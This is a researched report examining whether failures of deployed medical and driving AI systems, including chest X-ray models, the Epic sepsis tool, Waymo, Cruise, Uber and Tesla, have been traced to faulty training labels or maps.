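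None of the 42 causes in the study's list is about training data or annotation. Causes such as "error in labeling" and "labeling mix-ups" refer to the text on a product or supplied with it, which is what "labeling" means in US device regulation. If a company found that its software missed tumours because radiologists had outlined them wrongly in the training scans, it would probably have to choose "software design" or "other". The database also has a written reason for each recall, which could mention bad labels, but Chen and colleagues counted the standard causes.

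Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different set of categories. They followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days of approval. They sorted US reports of device problems and safety notices from 18 European countries into 27 broad types. Software problems were reported for 38 devices, and wrong or unexpected output for 26.

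A missed tumour could count as an output problem, but that category doesn't give the cause. The codes come from the *Adverse Events Terminology* of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The terminology has separate lists for the findings and conclusions of an investigation, where evidence of a cause would belong, but Ren and colleagues used only the list of device problems. Even with the other lists, a researcher could find a label fault only if the manufacturer had looked for one and reported it.

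Other studies have the same limitation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorts recalls into five groups, including "diagnostic or measurement errors" but nothing about data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 85 of 113 recalls to software issues such as wrong drug doses and lost scans. It also describes a test that gave false positives because the manufacturer had made its chemical probes incorrectly, so a wrong diagnosis need not come from the model. These studies report no recalls due to bad labels, but with these categories they were unlikely to identify any.

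### What a regulator asked Tesla

Regulators can demand internal documents that researchers never see, so an official investigation has a better chance of tracing a failure back to bad labels. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened investigation PE25012 into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), covering about 2.88 million vehicles. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires a fully attentive driver. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Drivers complained, for example, that cars had gone through red lights or entered oncoming lanes.

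Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem. An error that recurs in one place could come from a faulty map, an unusual arrangement of traffic lights, or training images in which annotators mislabeled similar lights. The summary does not explain what Tesla changed.

On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla 11 numbered requests in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). They cover incidents, software and map versions, driver warnings, tests, modifications and causes. None is specifically about labelling instructions, training data or label quality. The table compares the requests with the evidence a full trace needs.

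| Evidence needed | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| A specific label fault | Nothing directly, though it could appear among the causes of the problem or the reasons for a modification |
| The fault in the data behind the released version | The FSD version in each incident, but not the data used to train it |
| A matching error in the model | For each crash, whether the system correctly perceived signals, signs and lane markings |
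| An event in the world | Counts of incidents, vehicle logs, videos and police reports |
| Proof that corrected labels would have prevented it | The expected and actual effect of each modification, whatever it changed |

The letter's broad questions could still reveal a labeling fault. Request 11 covers Tesla's view of the "causal or contributory factor(s)" and how the failure came about. Request 9 covers every relevant change to the system's design, software or quality control, with the reason for it. If Tesla had rewritten a rule for labeling traffic lights because cars were running red ones, a complete answer should arguably include that change. But Tesla would have to know about the connection and consider it relevant. A company that had never checked its labels could truthfully answer all 11 requests without mentioning labels.

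There was some reason to ask directly. In a letter to NHTSA the following June, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) pointed out that former Tesla data labelers, who marked road features in videos from FSD-equipped cars, had criticised the technology.

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. Carrier Management (2026) reported that NHTSA gave the company five more weeks because Tesla had to review thousands of records by hand. According to Asianet Newsable, 8,313 records remained and Tesla could check about 300 a day. Its keyword searches returned many records unrelated to traffic violations, so even establishing what had happened took weeks.

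NHTSA then granted Tesla more extensions. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 4 March, moved the deadline for the requests about tests and modifications to 13 April. In another memo, the agency let Tesla answer the request about individual crashes in stages until 17 April. Those dates have passed, but there is no known public version of Tesla's answers and no known agency finding on what caused the violations.

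The answers may never become public. In PE24031, an earlier investigation of FSD, Tesla asked for confidential treatment of an entire response, so NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that no public version is available. Crash reports can be hard to use for the same reason. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

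PE24031 concerned crashes in glare, fog and airborne dust. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla analysed nine incidents and concluded that a later update "may have affected" three of them had it been installed at the time. This is the right sort of evidence because it addresses what would have happened with different software, but the summary does not report whether the update would have prevented those crashes or whether it included better labels. The document also mentions "data and labeling limitations" at Tesla, but these concerned the company's crash records, not its training images. NHTSA thinks they may have led to under-reporting.

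The agency then upgraded that investigation and asked about training data directly. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, concerns two versions of the software that recognises poor visibility. It requests the size of their training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, and the dates on which Tesla changed the data. It also asks how Tesla reduced false alarms, and lists "improved labeling" as one possible method. In August the agency granted Tesla a partial extension.

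These requests could help show whether a fault was in the data behind a particular version, which PE25012 does not cover. But the July letter does not request the labelling instructions, who the annotators were or how often they disagreed. It requests 10 random training examples of each condition that triggers the software's response to poor visibility. If 5% of the labels for a condition were wrong, a sample of 10 would have only a 40% chance of including at least one mislabelled example. If an annotator had wrongly marked an image of a road in blinding glare as clear, it would probably not be in the sample, because it would be filed under the wrong condition.

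## Which failures of medical AI have been traced to labels?

Researchers can often recheck medical labels years later because hospitals keep the images and patients' records. They have found serious faults in some of the best-known medical datasets this way. But the strongest evidence that labels made a deployed medical system fail concerns a program whose labels came from insurance costs rather than annotators.

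### Chest X-rays labeled by software

ChestX-ray14, released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients, labeled for 14 conditions. Software produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) describe the method in *ChestX-ray8*, which covers an earlier version with eight conditions. They ruled out Mechanical Turk because they thought people without medical training could not label disease on X-rays.

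Instead, two programs searched each report for the names of diseases. Hand-written rules then removed any disease that the radiologist had ruled out or only suspected. In the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple search might apply "clear of" only to the first disease. The rules used the sentence's grammar to remove all three. If the programs found no disease in a report, the image was labeled "Normal".

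The team had no correct labels for its own images, so it tested the software on 2,435 reports from another collection, which people had already annotated. Overall, 90% of the labels the software assigned were right, and it found 91% of those it should have. It found only 40% of the masses, though just 15 of the test reports had one. The test measured how well the software read reports, not whether the labels matched the images.

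For *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the Australian radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each condition. For most conditions, the share of positive labels that matched the image was 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation suggested. These figures are rough, because a share of 60% measured on 50 images has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and a second radiologist might have judged some images differently.

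The worst result was for emphysema. The label was supposed to mean damaged air sacs in the lungs, but doctors also use the word for air trapped under the skin, a different condition. Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya (2020) recount in *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* that 86% of the "emphysema" images Oakden-Rayner reviewed showed air under the skin. A model trained on these systematically wrong labels could learn to look for the wrong condition.

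Later projects had experts label some of the same images. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) found that the original labels agreed at best moderately with three of these expert label sets. Across the sets, agreement was slight or absent for pneumonia, emphysema, fibrosis and several other conditions. Some of the disagreement over pneumonia may not be anyone's mistake, because doctors usually need more than an X-ray to diagnose it. Agreement was much higher with a fourth set, in which a radiologist had drawn boxes around diseased areas. But Wang, Peng and colleagues had told that radiologist which disease to look for in each image, so this was not an independent check.

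Omissions from the reports can be a bigger problem than misread phrases. For *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026), Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues had radiologists review 2,160 examinations from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection with text-mined labels. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080 of them, but only 14 of those had a text-mined label for it. In 95% of the missed cases, the report didn't mention an enlarged heart at all, even to rule it out. A doctor looking for pneumonia may not record a heart that has been large for years.

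The same study found an enlarged heart in nearly half of the examinations labeled "No Finding". That share can't be applied to the whole collection, because exactly half of the examinations in this matched sample had an enlarged heart. The text-mined labels included too few positive cases for the researchers to train a model on them, so the study does not show how much the omissions would harm such a model.

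None of these faults is known to have caused a failure. There is no public evidence that any deployed product relied on ChestX-ray14's text-mined labels, and some developers knew that such labels were unreliable. *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes how Google Research had radiologists review about 37,000 images from ChestX-ray14 and an Indian hospital group, partly to reduce errors from text mining.

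### Chest drains and hidden stratification

A label can be correct and still omit a difference that matters to patients. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. In ChestX-ray14, the label "pneumothorax" can apply both to patients with a drain and to untreated patients.

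In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network that another researcher had trained on the dataset. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed a drain, and 80% did.

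The researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. When it flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without.

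A hospital would want such software mainly for patients not yet treated, but it performed worst on them, and the overall score did not show this. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification, meaning that a class contains unlabeled subgroups on which the model performs very differently. Here it came from a schema fault, because the list of labels did not separate treated from untreated cases.

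The network probably used the drains as a clue, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Patients with drains may have had larger pneumothoraces or more accurate labels. Separating these explanations would require retraining the network on data in which drains were equally common with and without a pneumothorax, or digitally removing the drains from the test images.

Hidden stratification also occurs where the labels are good. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture model built on a high-quality hospital dataset. The model found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so it missed about four.

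Wrong labels also seem to have contributed to a model's poor performance on worn joints in MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". Only 60% of the images in which a radiologist saw worn joints were labeled "abnormal". A model trained on MURA had an AUC of 0.76 for worn joints, against 0.91 overall. The researchers did not think the worn joints mattered much clinically, and suspect that radiologists often leave out findings they consider unimportant, as they seem to have done with the enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR.

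None of these experiments involved a model in use on patients, so they too show faults but no known failure. Companies still have reason to check their products for the same problem. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (2023), Tang, Seah and colleagues, most of them from the software company Annalise.ai, tested a chest X-ray model for hidden stratification.

### When the graders were wrong and the model was right

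Bad test labels can also make a model look worse than it is. China's Lifeline Express program photographs the backs of people's eyes to screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. In *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* (2024), Wang, Han and colleagues ran a screening model on 736,083 images the program had collected from 237,824 people.

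The labels came from graders with a qualification from England's National Health Service. One grader looked at each image and decided whether the patient needed a referral. A second grader checked all the images marked for referral and 15% of the rest, and a more senior grader settled disagreements. Most of the images labeled as not needing referral were therefore seen by only one grader.

The model's sensitivity was 79.6% against these labels, compared with 92.5% for an earlier version in validation. To find out whether labeling errors explained the gap, the researchers drew a random sample of images on which the model and the graders disagreed. Two ophthalmologists judged each image without seeing the model's or the graders' answer, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements.

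The ophthalmologists sided with the model on 560 of the 880 images (64%) where only the graders had called for a referral, and on 140 of the 2,710 (5%) where only the model had. The researchers then applied these rates to all the disagreements in the dataset.

| | Original labels | Estimated after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Images needing referral that the model flagged | 36,401 | about 39,400 |
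| Images needing referral that it missed | 9,339 | about 3,400 |
| Sensitivity | 79.6% | 92.1% |
| Other images that it flagged | 57,886 | about 54,900 |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 92.1% |

By this estimate, only 1.2% of labels were wrong, but correcting them raised sensitivity by 12.5 points. The effect was large because few people needed a referral. Graders had marked 45,740 images for referral, and about 5,900 of those labels (13%) were wrong. Almost all of these errors had been counted as cases the model missed. Some graders had apparently mistaken the effects of severe short-sightedness for retinopathy.

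However, the correction was biased in the model's favor, because the ophthalmologists re-examined only images on which the model and the graders disagreed. Any label they changed therefore moved toward the model's answer. Wang, Han and colleagues also checked some images on which the model and the graders agreed, and found errors in 5 of 200 referrals (2.5%) and 1 of 1,000 negatives (0.1%). If these rates hold for the whole dataset, sensitivity falls from 92.1% to about 90.5%. But a rate based on one error is very uncertain. If the true error rate among agreed negatives were 0.5%, sensitivity would be about 85%, and much of the improvement would disappear.

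Wrong labels also explain little of the model's drop in specificity. The earlier version reached 98.5%, and this one was still more than six points lower after the correction.

The labels in this case were faulty, but no deployed model is known to have failed because of them, since the researchers ran theirs on stored images. The graders' errors may have affected patients, though. Counted by image, most of the errors were, as Wang, Han and colleagues write, unnecessary referrals, which should not delay anyone's care. But their figures for people imply that about 1,740 needed a referral and had a label that did not call for one, while about 1,350 had a label that wrongly called for one. The researchers do not report what happened to them.

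### Health costs as a label for illness

The clearest case of a deployed system failing because of its labels involves no annotators. Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. This help is expensive, so they use software to choose who gets it. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used program of this kind, with the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

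The program used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Race was not an input. The hospital used the predicted cost as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the extra help and asked doctors to consider others above the 55th percentile.

Cost depends on how much care people receive as well as on how sick they are. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicts costs accurately reproduces this gap, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. At the cutoff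 for automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also tested the cause more directly by training new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. This comes close to the retraining test an investigator would want, although the researchers did not retrain the commercial program itself.

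This is a documented link, and the evidence for it is stronger than the grade requires. The developers chose the wrong target, which is a schema fault rather than careless annotation. The cost figures were presumably accurate, so checking the labels against patients' bills would have turned up little to correct, and hiring better annotators would not have helped.

Cost was an understandable label, because one aim of these programs is to save money, and other developers also used it. The model that predicted illness instead was worse at finding high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Illness counts are also imperfect, because they miss conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap in health could be larger than the study found.

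Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled in the program, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The study shows that sicker patients lost places to healthier ones, but without follow-up data on those who missed out, it doesn't show how many were harmed.

### The Epic sepsis model

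Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic labeled patients for its tool as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and set the start of the illness at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals bill differently, and clinicians miss some cases. The timing is also a problem, because if a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, an alert at 11:45 counts as an early warning even if the doctor was already ordering tests.

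Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model against a stricter definition of sepsis, closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 patients and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

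It is hard to tell how much of this shortfall the labels explain, because the Michigan test changed the definition of sepsis, the timing and the hospital all at once. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's own analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

The model's performance may also depend on the patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A study can evaluate a model on the highest score from a patient's whole stay or on every score along the way, and the two methods can give quite different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 and criticizes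 studies that judge such models in only one way.

Epic responded, in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better and produce fewer false alarms. That may be true, but it cannot explain the low AUC, which does not depend on the threshold a hospital chooses.

Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions at four US health systems for *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. They write that the old model's outcome labels "may have contributed" to its poor results, along with its use of antibiotics as an input and its limited ability to work in new hospitals. Epic also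 changed the type of model in the update and let each hospital tune it to local patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better labels.

Researchers consider the labels a likely cause of the Epic model's failure, but this is an inference, because nobody has published a test in which only the labels changed. Wong and colleagues' stricter reference standard counted an infection only if a clinician had ordered a culture and the patient had received antibiotics, so if everyone on the ward overlooked a case of sepsis, a correct alert would count as a false alarm. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the original model.

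### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments for cancer patients. Its labels came from leading specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, who helped train the system by giving it cases along with the treatments they would choose.

In *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments* (2018), Ross and Swetlitz of the health news outlet STAT reported on internal IBM presentations from 2017 that linked the bad recommendations to Watson's training data. The system had been trained on a small number of invented patients, with answers that reflected the views of a few specialists for each cancer. In one example, it suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a man who was already bleeding badly. The cancer center involved said it believed this was part of a test and that no real patient had received the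 advice.

This link is better graded as inferred than documented. IBM's own staff criticized the training cases, but mostly for how few there were and whose opinions they contained. They did not identify particular answers as wrong and trace them to particular recommendations. The specialists may have labeled every invented patient exactly as they would have treated a real one.

Watson's problems could have other causes. A small training set can produce bad advice even if every answer in it is right. Some of the disagreement between Watson and doctors elsewhere could reflect differences in national guidelines, in the drugs a hospital can get or in what patients can afford. A rejection by a doctor in another country does not by itself show that the recommendation was wrong or that a label caused it.

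### Crowds and medical images

No patient injury has been publicly traced to crowdsourced labels. The labels in the cases above came from text-mining software, trained graders, insurance claims, billing records and specialists. The absence of traced injuries is only weak evidence that none occurred, because recall records have no obvious category for faulty labels, and Purkayastha and colleagues argue that most failures of radiology AI come to light only through personal experience or social media posts.

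There is also evidence that people without medical training can do some of this work well. Cheplygina and colleagues wanted labels for chest drains so that researchers could check whether a model relies on the drains. Two team members with no medical background studied labeling guides, then independently marked whether each of 3,709 ChestX-ray14 images showed a drain. The team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain.

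A model trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.921 on other images labeled by the same two people. The more important test used images labeled by a board-certified radiologist, which the team received only near the end of the study. The AUC on those was 0.896, so the model's predictions largely matched the radiologist's labels for drains. The training and test images came from different patients.

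The pair also labeled four kinds of tube in about 1,000 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. Their agreement (kappa) with the existing labels was 0.91 for breathing tubes inserted through the neck and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for tubes that enter through the nose or mouth. Software had produced about 90% of the existing labels from reports, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean the two non-experts were wrong.

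These results are consistent with the decision by Wang, Peng and colleagues to avoid Mechanical Turk, because most people can learn to recognize a drain without being able to diagnose pneumonia. Cheplygina and colleagues cite a survey of 57 papers on medical crowdsourcing. In most of them, researchers found it workable, often for outlining structures. But many of the papers omitted how the workers were recruited, paid or trained, which makes their success hard to repeat.

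Two motivated researchers also differ from typical crowd workers. Cheplygina and colleagues warn that paid workers who switch between many kinds of task would probably spend less time learning this one. The spam that Rädsch and colleagues received from Mechanical Turk workers supports this concern. Even for drains, Cheplygina and colleagues recommend non-expert labels only for training, and advise against using them to claim that one model is better than another.

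## Which failures of self-driving and driver-assistance systems have been traced to labels?

Both driving failures with documented links to faulty labels involve maps. Many self-driving cars carry a detailed map on which people or software have marked features such as lanes, curbs and crosswalks. These marks are labels in a looser sense than those on training images, because the car uses them while driving instead of learning from them beforehand. A missing mark can therefore lead directly to a wrong maneuver, even if every model in the car has learned the right rules.

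### A pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. The car had no passengers and nobody was hurt. In June, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, its entire fleet, according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024) lists four conditions that together could cause such a collision. The pole had to stand within the boundaries of the road, with no "hard road edge" on the map between it and the drivable surface. The car's perception system had to give the pole a low "damage score". The pole had to be in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover. Finally, the pole could not be near anything else that the car would have avoided.

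Waymo dealt with the problem by updating its software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and by adding hard road edges to the map where they were missing. Every car had both updates by 6 June, four days before Waymo submitted the report.

Waymo lists the missing road edge as one of four conditions for the crash, so the link between the map error and the crash is documented. Waymo says all four conditions had to be present, so a correct map should have been enough to prevent the collision. But Waymo changed the map and the software within days of each other and has not published a test in which it corrected only the map.

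It is also unclear why the edge was missing. Waymo updated the map to make sure that it "meets Waymo specifications" near poles, which suggests that the old map did not meet the company's own rules. That would make the fault an omission rather than a bad instruction, unless Waymo tightened the rules after the crash. The company does not say who drew the map, which could have been the work of employees, a contractor or a program whose output nobody checked. The report lists both the cause of the defect and the supplier's name as "NR", for "not reported".

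The cause of the low damage score is less clear. The system must have detected the pole to score it, so it did not simply miss the object. Waymo does not define the score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision would do, so that a car can drive over a plastic bag but not into a post. If a model learned the score from examples that annotators had rated, a systematic label error could have taught it that some poles were harmless. Engineers could equally have written a formula for the score, with no annotators involved. No public evidence favors either explanation.

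### The Cruise dragging crash

A map error also played a part in a much more serious crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, the car's software classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. In a "semantic mapping error", the system also failed to recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane, so the car tried to move over. Cruise calls this error a contributing factor in the movement, not a leading cause.

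This link is also documented, but the label fault explains only part of what happened. It did not contribute to the first impact, and Cruise doesn't say who made the map or how the error got into it. A recall notice on NHTSA's website attributes the unwanted pullover to the car's Collision Detection Subsystem.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks that map errors are inevitable and that a safe car has to withstand them. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he points to several other chances to avoid the dragging. The car moved off about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, before remote staff could assess the situation. One of its cameras had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. A shortage of labeled training images of people lying partly under a car might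 explain that last failure, but nobody has shown this.

Koopman notes that Exponent found no hardware or software failure. He takes this as a reason to look for "functional insufficiencies", which arise when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. Investigators who look only for malfunctions could easily miss bad training labels, because software that correctly applies a rule it learned from wrong labels has not malfunctioned.

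### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records. The table is based on the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

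| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
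| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and the class largely determined the path it predicted. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and that an object classified as "other" would stay where it was. Each time an object's class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman had been crossing the road for several seconds, but the system treated her as a new object after each change.

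The lost time left the car too little room to stop. Uber had limited both the car's automatic braking, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. At the car's speed, a stop within those limits takes about 42 metres, ignoring any processing delay. The car was about 48 metres away when the system first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction then would have left just enough room. When the system recognized the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was only about 23 metres away.

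Even then, the car did not brake hard. To avoid sudden stops for false alarms, Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If maximum braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the system would only sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving the car.

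The operator had been looking down toward her phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

The system's list of classes included "pedestrian," the right class for a woman pushing a bicycle, so the changing classifications do not show that the label schema was at fault. A more specific class or a clear rule, like the one Rasch and Pai wrote for people pushing e-scooters, might have helped. If Uber's annotators had sometimes labeled such people as pedestrians and sometimes as bicyclists, a model could have learned to switch between the two, but there is no public evidence that they did. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a detailed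 technical account of the system, does not discuss training labels or annotators.

Better labels alone might have been enough, because the system could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and could measure their speed. But the system would probably have worked even with the wrong classes if it had kept the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Those positions would have shown an object moving steadily toward the car's lane.

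The clearest omission was in the prediction software, whose engineers had given vehicles and bicycles likely goals, such as following a lane, but had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. The crash is better described as the result of a wider design fault than of a schema fault. An important case was missing from a list, as in a schema fault, but engineers wrote the list for the prediction software, not for annotators. Investigators did not name bad labels as a cause or likely cause of the Tempe crash, so it is neither a documented nor an inferred link.

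Test operators told NTSB investigators that they routinely encountered the missing case, jaywalking pedestrians, while the cars were driving themselves. Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in each car and noted unexpected events on a laptop. Uber then gave this job to the person in the driver's seat, who could record an event on a tablet with a tap or two. Uber's staff therefore knew enough to find the gap, whether or not anyone told the engineers.

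After the crash, Uber replayed the sensor data through a newer version of the software. According to the NTSB, Uber reported that this version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for jaywalking and no longer held back emergency braking. Uber had also changed how the system combined data from different sensors, and made other changes that the NTSB does not list. This one simulation does not show why the software now recognized her. New training labels could be the reason, but so could the new way of combining sensor data.

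### Tesla's instructions about road signs

In 2024, Business Insider interviewed 17 current and former Tesla employees who labeled video clips from customers' cars. Some said the company had told them to disregard certain signs that banned U-turns or right turns at red lights, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs*. This meant they would not train the system to obey those signs, according to the Business Insider passage quoted in Jalopnik's *Tesla Workers Trained Autopilot To Ignore Road Signs*.

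If the accounts are accurate, this is an instruction fault, at least under traffic law. Like the rule about figures in glass, it would not be caught by a review or a test set that used the same instructions. The rule may have been deliberate. One former worker thought Tesla wanted the system to drive "like a human would", not like a robot that only follows rules. People sometimes make these turns without harm, but a city may ban turns on red at a junction because drivers there can't see people crossing, and a car trained to disregard the sign may not have learned why it is there.

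At least one worker said some annotators had objected. In *Tesla insider says working for Elon Musk's Autopilot-training team is like being part of 'dystopian company'*, a worker says supervisors sometimes listened and sometimes answered along the lines of "mind your business and your pay grade". A response like this removes a useful check. Business Insider's sources also described software that tracked their keystrokes. Some said they could lose their jobs if they fell five minutes short of a minimum of five to seven working hours, which would give them little reason to pause over an unclear sign.

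The evidence for this labeling fault rests on workers' accounts. Tesla has not published the instructions and did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment. It is not publicly known how long the instructions applied or which software versions were trained on the resulting labels, and nobody has publicly tied a crash to them.

Outsiders could look for an error that matches the reported instructions by comparing how often Tesla's cars turn right on red at junctions with and without a sign forbidding it. NHTSA is examining evidence in PE25012 that cars ran red lights, but that evidence would not be enough, because the instructions would explain only illegal right turns on red, not driving straight through a red light.

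### What Tesla's annotators saw on video

For an investigation published in May 2026, Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labelers and a former self-driving engineer. The labelers had reviewed footage from cars using Full Self-Driving (FSD) and recalled some that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles, did not brake on freeway off-ramps or drove into construction zones. Two remembered clips in which cars nearly hit children. Seven of the nine said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them.

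These accounts are evidence that FSD made dangerous mistakes, but not that labels caused them. Annotators see a failure on video, and usually can't tell whether the cause was an old label, a camera, the model or the planning software. They also can't say how common the failures were, because Tesla assigned them the clips and some teams worked specifically on near misses. Reuters did not see the footage, and Tesla did not respond to the news agency's detailed questions.

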